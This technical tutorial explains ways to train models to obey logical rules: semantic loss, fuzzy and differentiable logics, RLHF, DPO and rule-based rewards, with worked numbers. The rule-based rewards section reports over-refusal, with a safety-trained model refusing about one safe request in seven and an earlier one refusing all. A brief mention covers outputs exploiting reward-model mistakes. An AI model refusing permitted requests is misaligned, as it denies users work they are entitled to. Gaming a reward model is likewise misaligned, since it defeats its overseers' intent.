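A language model has no output labelled "P", so a developer has to get the probabilities another way. In *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025) prompt the model with a question such as "Is an albatross a bird?" and take the probability that the next token is "yes", or an equivalent, as the model's probability that the statement is true. Each statement has its own prompt, so separately sampled answers are independent. If a user asked the questions in one conversation, earlier answers could affect later ones and the calculation would no longer be exact.

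The rules connect the answers. "If an albatross is an animal, it is not a virus" has the same form as the tagging rule, and the untrained 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 broke it by answering that an albatross is a virus. Calanzone and colleagues trained on these types of rule:

- **Negation:** the model must accept exactly one of a statement and its negation.
- **Factual implication:** if the first statement implies the second, the answers must respect that, and the answer to the first must match a database of facts.
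- **Combined:** both of the above in one formula, with negations of both statements.

For each rule, the training program collects the relevant "yes" probabilities, feeds them into the compiled circuit and adjusts the model to lower the loss. Compiling a rule and computing its loss took about 2.5 milliseconds.

The main data came from BeliefBank, a collection of simple facts and implications. The training set had 1,072 facts about seven entities, and the test set had 12,636 facts about 85 entities. There were 2,224 general implications, such as "a bird can fly". *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (Calanzone, Teso and Vergari, 2024), an earlier version of the work, reports that applying the implications to specific entities gave 14,005 rules for training and 169,913 for testing.

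In the first experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Macaw-Large, a question-answering model with 770 million parameters. They compared the semantic loss with ordinary cross-entropy on the facts, and with ConCoRD, which leaves the model unchanged and uses a logic solver to correct contradictory answers afterwards. The "restricted facts" in the table exclude those that appear only as conclusions of a rule, so the model had to infer most conclusions. The consistency score is the share of implications whose second statement the model accepts, out of those whose first statement it accepts.

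| Method | F1 on test facts | Consistency on test implications |
|---|---|---|
| no fine-tuning | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| ConCoRD | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| cross-entropy, restricted facts | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| semantic loss, restricted facts | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| cross-entropy, 5% of all facts | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| semantic loss, 5% of all facts | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| cross-entropy, 75% of all facts | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| semantic loss, 75% of all facts | 0.95 | 0.98 |

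The semantic loss had a large advantage when the training facts left out most conclusions, and none when they included 75% of all facts. The formula explains much of this difference. Once the database records "an albatross is a bird" as true, the implication requires a "yes" to both that statement and "an albatross can fly", so the semantic loss becomes cross-entropy on both answers. In effect, the rule supplies the missing label for the second statement. Cross-entropy training on the restricted facts lacks that label, and since about 90% of the facts are false, the model trained this way learned to answer "no" to nearly everything.

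A second experiment tested whether training on one type of rule helps with others. The researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and scored it on test facts, negation, implication and reverse implication ("if it is not an animal, it is not a bird"). Implication has two scores, one that takes the truth of the first statement from the database and one that takes it from the model's own answer.

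| Llama 2 model and training | Facts (F1) | Implication, database | Implication, own answers | Reverse implication, database | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, none | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| 7B, cross-entropy on facts | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 7B, negation rules | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| 7B, factual implication rules | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.01 |
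| 7B, combined rules | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| 70B, none | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.13 |

Training on factual implications brought the implication scores close to 1 but reduced the negation score to 0.01, so the model almost always gave the same answer to a statement and its negation. Training on negation helped with reverse implication but made the model's own answers much less consistent on ordinary implication. A developer therefore cannot assume that training on one rule will improve another. Training on the combined rules gave the best average score, well above that of the much larger untrained model, but the model still broke roughly a fifth to a quarter of the tested implications.

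The researchers also measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts ordinary text less well. It rose from 52.3 to 62.2 after training on the combined rules, compared with 116.9 after cross-entropy training on the facts. They judge that the combined rules did not harm fluency, but the increase is not negligible. For the newer Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, perplexity did not change and the average consistency score rose from 0.52 to 0.78.

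The gains were smaller on less similar data. After training on 1,227 rules about six broad categories, such as "dog" and "boat", the model's average score on 432 narrower ones rose from 0.53 to 0.65, though its score for reverse implication fell from 0.84 to 0.59. The implication-trained and combined models also outperformed the original on longer chains of science statements, but training on negation alone did not help.

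These scores come from the model's most likely answer to each question, so the Jensen bound does not apply to them. They are also sensitive to the prompt format, which Calanzone and colleagues list as a limitation and partly address by training on a mixture of formats.

### Rules about whole sequences

The sum is even harder to compute when a language model writes free text, because each token depends on the ones before it. Even the probability that the tenth token is a given word requires a sum over every possible choice of the first nine. Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2023) note in *A Pseudo-Semantic Loss for Autoregressive Models with Logical Constraints* that computing the probability of such a one-variable rule is already #P-hard. Ordinary training avoids this problem because it needs only the probability of one complete text. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* points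 out that the semantic loss for the rule "the next tokens are exactly these" equals the usual cross-entropy.

Ahmed and colleagues' pseudo-semantic loss replaces the full sum with a local one:

1. Sample a sequence from the model.
2. For each position, try every possible token while keeping the rest of the sequence fixed, and compute how probable each alternative is.
3. Treat the positions as independent, with these probabilities, and use a circuit to compute the chance that the rule holds.
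4. Take minus the logarithm of that chance as the loss.

To check the accuracy of this approximation with the tagging model, suppose the model first outputs P with probability 0.5, then outputs Q with probability 0.1 if P is present and 0.9 if it is not. The true satisfaction probability is 0.95. Multiplying the overall probabilities of P and Q, both 0.5, would give 0.75. The local method, averaged over possible samples, gives about 0.88, which is closer but still too low. If the two probabilities for Q are swapped, so that Q usually follows P, the true value is 0.55 and the local method gives about 0.62, which is too high. Because the approximation can be too high, a low pseudo-semantic loss does not guarantee an upper limit on the violation rate.

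It can still be useful for training. Ahmed and colleagues report that it made networks' outputs on sudoku and path-finding much more likely to be valid. They also fine-tuned a language model with a rule that forbids a list of toxic words, and found that an external classifier rated its text much less toxic while perplexity barely rose.

Rules about order need a different kind of circuit. In *Neuro-Symbolic Predictive Process Monitoring*, Mezini, Umili and colleagues (2025) train networks to predict the remaining steps of a business process, such as a hospital admission or a travel request. Their rules have forms like "every a must eventually be followed by b". A program converts each rule into an automaton, a small machine that reads the steps in order and stores only what it needs to check the rule, in this case whether any a has yet to be followed by a b.

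One version of their loss is computed at each step of a real training sequence. It adds up the probabilities of every next symbol that would make the rule impossible to satisfy, subtracts the total from 1, and takes the negative logarithm of the result. In their example, the correct sequence is c, a, c, b, end. Ending the sequence after the a but before the b would break the rule, and the network assigns "end" a probability of 0.15 at the first step where this could happen and 0.2 at the second. The loss, averaged over the five steps, is (−ln 0.85 − ln 0.8)/5, or about 0.077.

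This local loss can be zero even when the generated sequences break the rule. A network that never ends a sequence while b is due, but also never produces b, makes no irreversible mistake at any step and runs until the length limit. The local loss also covers only prefixes from the training data, whereas in use the network continues from its own earlier predictions.

The other version, the global loss, generates complete sequences and estimates the probability that they satisfy the rule. A true-or-false verdict on a sampled sequence has no gradient, so the method uses softened samples, in which each step is a set of probabilities concentrated on one choice, and an automaton that can process them. If three sampled sequences score 0.17, 0.80 and 0.02, the average is 0.33 and the loss is about 1.11. The global loss can handle rules that can only be checked once a sequence is complete, but training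 with it is slower and noisier.

Mezini and colleagues tested both versions on three real event logs and replaced up to 40% of the training events with random ones. At that level, only 4.4% of the training sequences in the hospital log still obeyed all the rules. Without a rule loss, 58.9% of predictions satisfied the rules, compared with 98.8% with the local loss and 99.8% with the global loss. Similarity to the real sequences stayed about the same. The weight of the rule loss still mattered, as only 92.4% of predictions on the hospital log satisfied the rules when the global loss made up 5% of the total.

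The test conditions favoured the rules. The researchers extracted the rules from the test sequences, kept those that at least 85% of the sequences satisfied, and then removed every training and test sequence that broke any of them. In practice, a developer would have to write the rules before seeing future cases, and some of those cases would be legitimate exceptions.

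## Fuzzy and other differentiable logics: training on a degree of truth

For some rules, computing the semantic loss takes an exponentially large circuit. Differentiable logics avoid the circuit by replacing each "and", "or", "not" and "if" in the formula with an arithmetic operation, so the computation grows only with the length of the formula. The result is a degree of truth, which generally isn't a probability, so a developer needs a separate argument about what a given score proves.

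### Fuzzy connectives

Logicians developed fuzzy logic for vague statements such as "the room is warm". It gives each statement a truth value between 0 (false) and 1 (true). Three versions are common in machine learning:

| Logic | x and y | x or y | if x then y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | min(x, y) | max(x, y) | 1 if x ≤ y, otherwise y |
| Łukasiewicz | max(0, x + y − 1) | min(1, x + y) | min(1, 1 − x + y) |
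| Product | xy | x + y − xy | 1 if x ≤ y, otherwise y/x |

When x and y are exactly 0 or 1, all three logics give the ordinary truth table, but they differ for values in between. If P and Q have truth values 0.6 and 0.9, and "not x" has the value 1 − x, then "not P or not Q" scores 0.4 in Gödel logic, 0.5 in Łukasiewicz logic and 0.46 in product logic. The product score equals the probability that the formula is satisfied when the tags are independent, because x + y − xy is the probability that at least one of two independent events happens. This equality fails for formulas that repeat a variable.

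Unlike the semantic loss, fuzzy logics may score "if P then not Q" and "not P or not Q" differently. Under the definitions in the table's "if" column, the rule scores 0.1 in Gödel logic and 0.17 in product logic, and only Łukasiewicz logic gives the same score as before. A developer can remove the discrepancy by defining "if x then y" as "not x or y", which in product logic is 1 − x + xy.

The definition of "not" is also a choice. *Taming Differentiable Logics with Coq Formalisation* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2024) uses 1 − x. *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) follows the logicians' definition for Gödel and product logic, where "not x" is 1 if x is exactly 0 and 0 otherwise. Under this second definition, the tagging rule scores 0 at p = 0.6 and q = 0.9 and stays at 0 after any small change, so gradient descent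 has no slope to follow.

### Logic Tensor Networks

Luciano Serafini and Artur d'Avila Garcez introduced Logic Tensor Networks (LTNs) in 2016. An LTN connects first-order logic, which can talk about objects and "all" of them, to a neural network. It does this by grounding, which means giving every symbol a numerical meaning:

- A constant, such as the name of one document, becomes a vector of numbers.
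- A variable, such as x in "for all documents x", becomes a batch of such vectors.
- A predicate, such as Personal(x) or Publish(x), becomes a network that takes a vector and returns a truth value between 0 and 1.

The tagging rule is now "for all x, if Personal(x) then not Publish(x)". Fuzzy connectives give it a truth value for each document, and the LTN combines these into one. If eᵢ is the error for document i, meaning 1 minus the rule's truth value there, a common formula for "for all" over n documents is:

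truth = 1 − ((e₁ᵐ + … + eₙᵐ)/n)^(1/m)

The exponent m sets how much the lowest truth values count. Suppose the rule is fully true for nine documents and has a truth value of 0.46 for the tenth. With m = 1, the formula is a plain average and gives 0.946. It gives 0.83 with m = 2 and 0.60 with m = 8, and approaches the minimum, 0.46, as m grows. A large m therefore concentrates training on the documents that most violate the rule, which also makes training sensitive to a single mislabelled document.

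Labels can also enter as formulas. If people labelled document d as personal data that should stay private, the developer adds "Personal(d)" and "not Publish(d)". Training raises a combined truth value for all the formulas, often by minimising 1 minus that value. At p = 0.6 and q = 0.9, the truth values are 0.6 and 0.1 for the two label formulas and 0.46 for the rule under the product connectives. Combining them with the same kind of mean and m = 2 gives 0.35. Training on the rule alone would mainly lower the network's score for P. With the labels included, the first step lowers Q's score about five times as fast as P's, which is the right correction for this document.

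During training, "for all" covers only the documents in the batch. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2023), in *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems*, point out that replacing an infinite "for all" with a batch loses soundness. The gap is obvious for a robustness rule, which covers infinitely many altered images. DL2 handles such rules by searching for an input that violates the rule and training on it. Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2023), in *Logic of Differentiable Logics*, object that this search lies outside DL2's formal language, and propose a common language for differentiable logics that includes both finite and infinite quantifiers.

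### DL2 and Quantitative Linear Logic

DL2, which Fischer and colleagues introduced in 2019, measures how far an output is from satisfying a rule. Its values run from 0, for true, upwards without limit. The basic statements are comparisons:

- The loss for x ≤ y is max(x − y, 0).
- "And" adds the losses of its parts.
- "Or" multiplies them.

DL2 has no operation for "not". The developer reverses the comparison instead, so "not x ≤ y" becomes "y < x". For the tagging model, "P is absent" becomes p ≤ 0.5, and the whole rule has the loss

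max(p − 0.5, 0) × max(q − 0.5, 0) = 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04

DL2 uses absolute differences, so its penalty depends on the units. The 2023 comparison by Flinkow and colleagues gives the example of 21 ≤ 20 and 21,000 ≤ 20,000. DL2 penalises the second a thousand times as much as the first, while their fuzzy version of "≤" uses relative differences and scores the two almost equally.

In Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL), from Flinkow and colleagues' 2026 paper, truth values range over the whole number line. Lower values are truer, and a formula counts as true when its value is 0 or less. For the tagging model, the natural value of "not P" is the unbounded score from which the model computes p, a = ln(p/(1 − p)), which is above 0 exactly when p is above one half. For "not Q" it is b = ln(q/(1 − q)). In the running example, a is 0.41 and b is 2.20.

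The hard version of QLL uses the minimum for "or" and the maximum for "and". Training uses soft versions:

a or b = −(1/k) × ln(e^(−ka) + e^(−kb))

a and b = (1/k) × ln(e^(ka) + e^(kb))

The soft versions approach the minimum and maximum as the hardness, k, grows. The rule "not P or not Q" scores 0.25 with k = 1 and 0.41 with k = 5, which matches the hard value to two decimal places.

QLL computes "if" by subtracting the value of the first part from the value of the second. "If P then not Q" therefore has the value a + b, which is 0 or less only when p + q ≤ 1. At p = 0.9 and q = 0.2 the rule counts as false, even though thresholding attaches only P, which satisfies the rule. The "or" form avoids this problem. Flinkow and colleagues used it for a classifier that must not report two opposite faces of a die as visible together.

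### Which tag each loss pushes down

The table below gives the loss for the running example and its slope with respect to the network's unbounded scores for P and Q. A larger slope means the first step of gradient descent lowers that score more. For the fuzzy logics, the loss is 1 minus the truth value.

| Logic and form of the rule | Loss | Slope for P | Slope for Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel, "not P or not Q" | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0 |
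| Gödel, "if P then not Q" | 0.90 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Łukasiewicz, either form | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Product, "not P or not Q" | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Product, "if P then not Q" | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| DL2 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| QLL, "or" form, k = 1 | 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| QLL, "or" form, k = 5 | 0.41 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 |
| Semantic loss | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.12 |

In one Gödel row, training removes the "personal data" tag and leaves "publish" unchanged, and in the other it does the reverse. If the document does contain personal data, the first repair is the dangerous one. Most of the other rows favour removing P, as the semantic loss does. DL2 favours this more strongly than product logic because p is only 0.1 above the threshold, while q is 0.4 above it.

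The slopes also vary in overall size, so a penalty weight that suits one logic may be far too small for another. In the 2023 study, Flinkow and colleagues tried a range of fixed weights for each logic. They warn that a poor weight can make an operator that should do well perform worse than one that should do badly. In 2026, Flinkow and colleagues adjusted the weight during training to keep the rule's gradient half as large as the task's.

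That study tested several versions of "if" on image classifiers, with rules such as "if the image may be a car, then 'truck' must be at least as probable as 'dog'". To leave room for the rules to help, the researchers trained on 10% of Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and half of CIFAR-10 (pictures of animals and vehicles), and made a tenth of the labels wrong.

| Version of "if" | Fashion-MNIST: correct class | Fashion-MNIST: rule holds | CIFAR-10: correct class | CIFAR-10: rule holds |
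|---|---|---|---|---|
| no rule loss | 77.6% | 84.3% | 79.1% | 48.7% |
| DL2 | 77.9% | 89.2% | 78.6% | 52.2% |
| Gödel | 63.5% | 91.3% | 77.7% | 81.6% |
| Łukasiewicz | 64.6% | 97.3% | 76.1% | 87.8% |
| Product, y/x | 67.3% | 95.5% | 74.8% | 88.7% |
| Product, 1 − x + xy | 76.8% | 92.6% | 79.1% | 80.5% |

The Gödel "if" and the y/x version both lost accuracy. Flinkow and colleagues expected this, because the Gödel version gives no training signal to the first part of an "if", and the slope of y/x becomes very large as x approaches 0. The weights are another possible cause. On Fashion-MNIST, the three versions that lost more than ten points of accuracy had weights of 3 or 4, while 1 − x + xy had a weight of 0.8. Because both the logic and the weight vary in the table, it doesn't isolate the effect of the logic.

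### Shadow-lifting and the no-go theorem

Suppose a rule joins two clauses with "and", and their truth values are 0.1 and 0.2. If training raises the second to 1.0, the output has come closer to obeying the whole rule. Gödel logic scores the rule at 0.1 both before and after, because it takes the lowest truth value among the clauses. A connective is shadow-lifting if improving any one clause always improves the rule's overall truth value. Formally, when all the clauses have the same non-zero value, the slope of the overall value with respect to each clause must be positive.

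Two other properties are desirable. "And" is idempotent if "A and A" scores the same as A, so writing a clause twice makes no difference. It is associative if "(A and B) and C" scores the same as "A and (B and C)". In 2020, Varnai and Dimarogonas proved that no connective on the real numbers can be idempotent, associative and shadow-lifting at once.

A short argument shows why. Write the connective as A(x, y), assume it is differentiable, and suppose it has all three properties.

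1. Idempotence gives A(x, x) = x. Raise the second value slightly, from x to y. By shadow-lifting, the result c = A(x, y) is slightly above x.
2. Associativity gives A(x, c) = A(x, A(x, y)) = A(A(x, x), y) = A(x, y) = c.
3. Raising the second value from x to c therefore raises the result from x to c, which is a slope of 1. The same argument gives a slope of 1 for the first value.
4. Raising both values together must then raise the result twice as fast as the values themselves. But A(x, x) = x means that it rises exactly as fast, which is a contradiction.

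Each logic therefore lacks at least one of the properties. STL in this table is Varnai and Dimarogonas's logic, which is based on signal temporal logic, a language for rules about signals over time. The last column gives the slope for each of n clauses when they all have the value v.

| "And" in | Idempotent | Associative | Shadow-lifting | Slope per clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | yes | yes | no | none if another clause is worse |
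| Łukasiewicz | no | yes | no | 0 when the values are low |
| Product | no | yes | yes | v^(n−1) |
| DL2 | no | yes | yes | 1 |
| STL | yes | no | yes | 1/n |
| QLL, soft | no | yes | yes | 1/n |

Without idempotence, the way a developer writes a rule changes the training. In DL2, a clause that appears twice counts double. In soft QLL, "A and A" exceeds A only by the constant (ln 2)/k, but when the rule has other clauses, the repeated one still gets a double share of the gradient. This matters most when a program generates the clauses and nobody checks for duplicates.

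STL's "and" is a weighted average that leans towards the worst clause. It is not associative, so the result depends on how the clauses are grouped. With its parameter set to 1, combining the values 1 and 2 first and then combining the result with 3 gives 1.62, while starting with 2 and 3 gives 1.28. STL therefore defines "and" for a whole list of clauses at once.

A positive slope can still be too small to be useful. With 20 clauses at 0.5, the slope of their product with respect to any one clause is 0.5 to the power 19, or about two in a million. Taking the logarithm of the truth value fixes this by turning the product into a sum. In DL2 and the fuzzy logics, the slope drops to zero once the rule holds, so the loss doesn't distinguish barely satisfying the rule from satisfying it by a wide margin. QLL and STL values can keep improving after the rule is satisfied, which gives the model a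 margin and helps a search find violations nearby.

The experimental case for shadow-lifting is weaker than the theoretical one. The 2023 study compared versions of "and" on images of traffic signs. Without a rule loss, the rule held for 50.0% of images. It held for 74.2% with Gödel logic, 77.3% with DL2 and 78.4% with Łukasiewicz logic, so DL2, the only one of the three that is shadow-lifting, came second. In 2026, Flinkow and colleagues interpreted their results as support for shadow-lifting, but product logic, which has the property, did about as well in their tests as the fuzzy logics without it. They acknowledge that the range of values, which fuzzy logic limits to 0 to 1, may explain part of the difference.

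### What a zero or negative loss proves

Fischer and colleagues proved the simplest theorem, which is that DL2's loss is zero exactly when the formula holds. If the tagging loss is zero for a document, p or q is at most 0.5, so thresholding can't attach both tags. The theorem covers only the comparisons in the formula. For example, the loss is also zero at p = 0.5 and q = 1, but a system that samples its tags would then break the rule half the time.

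In 2024, Affeldt and colleagues defined a fuzzy logic as sound if every formula with the value 1 is true in ordinary logic and every formula with the value 0 is false. Gödel and product logic are sound in this sense, but Łukasiewicz logic isn't. With the paper's fuzzy version of "=", the statement "1 = 2" has a truth value of 2/3, so Łukasiewicz logic gives "1 = 2 or 1 = 2" the value min(1, 4/3) = 1, even though it is false in ordinary logic.

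The definition does not cover values between 0 and 1, which are nearly all that a trained network produces. In product logic, the tagging rule has the value 1 only if p or q is exactly 0. No output could then break the rule, under either thresholding or sampling, but a probability computed from a finite score never reaches 0. Gödel logic, which uses minimum and maximum, has the poorest gradients, but its score is more informative. If no tag probability is exactly 0.5, rounding the probabilities to 0 or 1 before applying minimum, maximum and 1 − x gives the same result as rounding afterwards. So if a formula built from these operations scores above 0.5, the thresholded output obeys it. This does not hold in product logic. At p = q = 0.6, the tagging rule scores 0.64, but thresholding attaches both tags and breaks the rule.

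QLL's theorem applies to its hard version, whose value is 0 or less exactly when the formula is true. Under the paper's own definition of "true", "if" means the comparison described earlier, and a statement and its negation both count as true when the value is exactly 0.

Training uses the soft version, for which the theorem fails. At p = q = 0.6 and k = 1, the soft loss for "not P or not Q" is −0.29, although thresholding attaches both tags, which breaks the rule. For this small rule the gap is bounded, because the soft "or" of two values is at most (ln 2)/k below their minimum. A soft loss of −0.69 or less with k = 1, or −0.14 or less with k = 5, would therefore prove that the thresholded tags obey the rule. Flinkow and colleagues call the lack of such a bound in general part of their biggest theoretical limitation.

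Each of these results applies to a single input and the parameters that produced its loss. DL2 losses are never negative, so an average of zero over a thousand documents proves the rule for the thresholded tags of all thousand. QLL losses can be negative, so they can cancel out in an average. If one document has a hard loss of −4.6 and another has 0.41, the average is about −2.1, but the second document still gets both tags.

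### Machine-checked proofs

Many early claims about these logics rested on handwritten proofs, some of them incomplete. Both papers by Affeldt and colleagues re-prove the claims in Coq (now called Rocq), a proof assistant that accepts a theorem only if it can check every step of the proof. They encode the formulas in dependent type theory, where a type can carry conditions. For instance, DL2 doesn't define "not", so the type of DL2 formulas rules out any formula that contains it.

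The 2024 work exposed several errors. The researchers had earlier tried to prove Yager logic sound by analogy with other fuzzy logics, but Yager logic generalises Łukasiewicz logic and, like it, is unsound. The published proof that STL is shadow-lifting covered only one of two non-trivial cases. The researchers completed the proof, which required adding L'Hôpital's rule, a standard theorem about limits, to the proof assistant's library.

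Soundness for STL proved harder to state than expected. One version defined "true" as positive infinity, and its proof succeeded only because no formula reaches that value. Another counted every value of 0 or more as true, since STL treats higher values as truer. But "3 = 3" has the value 0, and so does its negation, so both came out true. The researchers settled on the second version but removed "not" from the language. Their soundness proof for DL2 also leaves out "not".

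The 2026 paper uses "soundness" in a different sense. It gives formal rules for deriving one formula from others and proves, for several logics including DL2, that the rules preserve the order of the truth values. In DL2, for example, if B can be derived from A, B is at least as true as A. It leaves the link to ordinary true-or-false logic, including comparisons, for future work.

The machine-checked theorems can support software that translates a written rule into a loss. Vehicle, a specification language for neural networks, translates a rule into both a training loss and an input for a verifier, so a translation error could make a developer train on one rule and verify another. The formalisation does not model neural networks or their training, and its theorems do not show that gradient descent will reach a loss low enough to prove the rule.

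## Training on the same rule through rewards and preferences

Reward-based fine-tuning needs a score for each output. For the tagging model, the score could come from people who compare pairs of tag sets, from a second language model that grades each output against written instructions, or from a program that checks the rule "if P then not Q".

### Learning a score from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to train language models on human judgments. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) describes three stages. Developers first fine-tune the model on good example answers. They then train a second network, the reward model, on people's choices between pairs of answers. Finally, they adjust the fine-tuned model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model.

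The reward model usually relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, which converts two scores into a probability:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1/(1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the output people chose. Suppose a document contains personal data, and nine in ten labellers prefer the output "P only" to "P and Q". The loss is lowest when the score for "P only" is higher by ln 9, or about 2.2.

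A reward model predicts preferences from the difference between two outputs' scores. Adding 100 to every score leaves the predictions unchanged, so no particular score separates outputs that obey the rule from outputs that break it. The size of the difference reflects how consistently labellers agreed. If labellers reject a clumsy phrase as consistently as a privacy leak, the model learns the same difference for both.

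### The best result under a KL penalty

The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model helps to prevent strange outputs that exploit the reward model's mistakes. With weight b, the objective is:

objective = average reward − b × KL

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(new probability/starting probability) over the new model's outputs. It is zero when the two models are identical.

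If the reward is 1 for obeying the rule and 0 for breaking it, we can calculate the best possible result on one document. Let v be the starting model's probability of breaking the rule, and let u be the new model's.

1. Changing the balance among the outputs that obey the rule earns no reward and increases the KL penalty. The same is true among the outputs that break it. The optimum therefore keeps the proportions within each group and changes only u.
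2. The objective becomes (1 − u) − b × [u ln(u/v) + (1 − u) ln((1 − u)/(1 − v))].
3. Setting its slope to zero gives u/(1 − u) = v/(1 − v) × e^(−1/b).

Training to the optimum divides the odds of a violation by e^(1/b). Solving for u gives:

u = v/(v + (1 − v)e^(1/b))

| Starting violation rate | b = 1 | b = 0.5 | b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27% | 12% | 0.005% |
| 10% | 3.9% | 1.5% | 0.0005% |
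| 0.1% | 0.04% | 0.01% | 0.000005% |

The violation rate falls quickly as b shrinks, but it never reaches zero unless it started there. Only the ratio of the reward to b matters, so a reward of 2 with b = 1 has the same effect as a reward of 1 with b = 0.5. With a learned score, the gap between the scores of obeying and violating outputs replaces the reward of 1. If every obeying output scores 2.2 above every violation and b is 1, a 10% violation rate falls to about 1.2%.

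The formula applies to each document separately, so a low average violation rate can include documents with very high rates. At b = 0.5, a document with a starting violation rate of 99% still has a rate of 93% at the optimum. If the other nine documents in a set of ten never break the rule, the average starts at 9.9% and ends at 9.3%.

The first step of the calculation also shows that rewarding only the rule doesn't change the relative proportions of the permitted outputs. In the running example, with p = 0.6 and q = 0.9, most of the starting model's permitted outputs are Q alone, and the optimum keeps that proportion. With b = 0.1, the optimum almost eliminates the forbidden pair, but about 78% of its outputs are "publish" with no "personal data" tag. If the document does contain personal data, training has replaced violations with undetected leaks, much as the semantic loss did. To prevent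 this, the developer has to reward correct tags as well.

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. It uses the KL optimum in reverse. At the optimum, an output's score equals b × ln(new probability/starting probability) plus a constant that is the same for every output to that input. The constant cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one score from the other, which leaves a loss in terms of the model's own probabilities:

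DPO loss = −ln(1/(1 + e^(−b × d)))

Here d is ln(new probability / starting probability) for the preferred output minus the same quantity for the rejected one. The loss is differentiable, and a program can compute it exactly for each pair without sampling. A developer who has a program that checks the rule can build the pairs automatically by matching an output that obeys the rule with one that breaks it.

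But the loss depends only on how the two outputs have moved relative to each other. In this example, "P only" is the preferred output and "P and Q" the rejected one:

| Output | Starting probability | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| P only (preferred) | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| P and Q (rejected) | 0.54 | 0.027 |
| Q only | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| neither | 0.04 | 0.043 |

With b = 1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.10, even though the preferred output has become half as likely and the model now publishes the document 93% of the time. The other two outputs in this example obey the rule, but free text can break a rule in countless ways. Probability taken from one rejected answer can move to violations that no preference pair contains, so a low DPO loss does not limit the violation rate.

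### Preference losses as logical formulas

*Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (Richardson, Srikumar and Sabharwal, 2024) shows that DPO and several of its variants are generalised semantic losses, which relates them to the rule losses in the last two sections. The paper defines W as "the model accepts the preferred output" and L as "the model accepts the rejected output", and each statement is true with the probability that the model gives to that output. Many of these losses are based on the formula "if L then W", which means that whenever the model accepts the rejected output, it should accept the preferred one too.

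The semantic loss can be written using the ratio of the total probability of the assignments that satisfy a formula to the total probability of those that violate it. Preference losses have the same form, but they leave out some assignments or count some twice. The table shows this for ORPO and CPO, two variants that don't use a reference model.

| W | L | Plain semantic loss for "if L then W" | ORPO | CPO |
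|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | for | for | for |
| no | yes | against | against | against |
| yes | yes | for | left out | both for and against |
| no | no | for | left out | left out |

No single formula can reproduce CPO under the ordinary semantic loss, because CPO counts one row on both sides, so Richardson and colleagues had to extend the definition. DPO adds the starting model to CPO, and its formula combines two conditions. If the starting model accepts the preferred output and the new model accepts the rejected one, the new model must also accept the preferred one. If the starting model accepts only the preferred output, the new model must not accept the rejected one. Richardson and colleagues find it hard to justify from first principles which rows DPO counts.

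They calculate that DPO's four probabilities allow up to 4.3 billion losses of this kind. They tried a few simpler ones on a language model with half a billion parameters, and another language model judged the answers. The best new loss won 52.0% of comparisons against CPO, while the plain semantic loss for "if L then W" won 46.0%.

The formulas describe which outputs the model accepts, not what those outputs contain. Even a model that satisfied "if L then W" for every training pair would satisfy "if P then not Q" only to the extent that it had learned that rule from the pairs.

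### Rules graded by a language model

Human comparisons of answers are a slow and imprecise way to communicate a detailed rule. Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) that some labellers ranked answers about self-harm higher if they gave a US hotline number, which would not help users elsewhere. The researchers instead split their policy into true-or-false statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" and "criticises the user". A language model, called the grader, estimates the probability that each statement is true.

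The method turns these estimates into a reward as follows:

1. Written rules sort combinations of statements into classes, such as "ideal" or "unacceptable". The program multiplies the relevant probabilities to estimate how likely an answer is to belong to each class.
2. The reward is a weighted sum of the statement and class probabilities, plus the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness.
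3. A fitting program chooses the weights so that the total reward ranks sample answers in the order the rules require.

Like the semantic loss, the first step multiplies probabilities as though the statements were independent, but its probabilities come from a grader that reads the finished answer. The method needed only 518 human-labelled answers, which the researchers used to tune the grader's prompts. On those answers, the largest grader judged 93.6% of the statements correctly, and the smallest judged 43.8% correctly.

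Mu and colleagues compared three versions of a large model on 353 prompts. Researchers who knew the policy judged the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

| Training | No disallowed content | Did not refuse a safe request | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| helpfulness comparisons only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| plus human safety comparisons | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| plus rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

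Rule-based rewards had the best F1, which combines the two percentages, but not the lowest violation rate. The model trained on human comparisons broke the single rule "no disallowed content" less often. On 790 unsafe prompts from real users, the grader found disallowed content in 0.2% of that model's answers, against 4.0% with rule-based rewards. But that model also refused about one safe request in seven. An earlier version had refused every safe request in the evaluation and scored perfectly on safety, just as a tagging model can satisfy its rule by never publishing anything.

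### Verifiable rewards and the semantic loss

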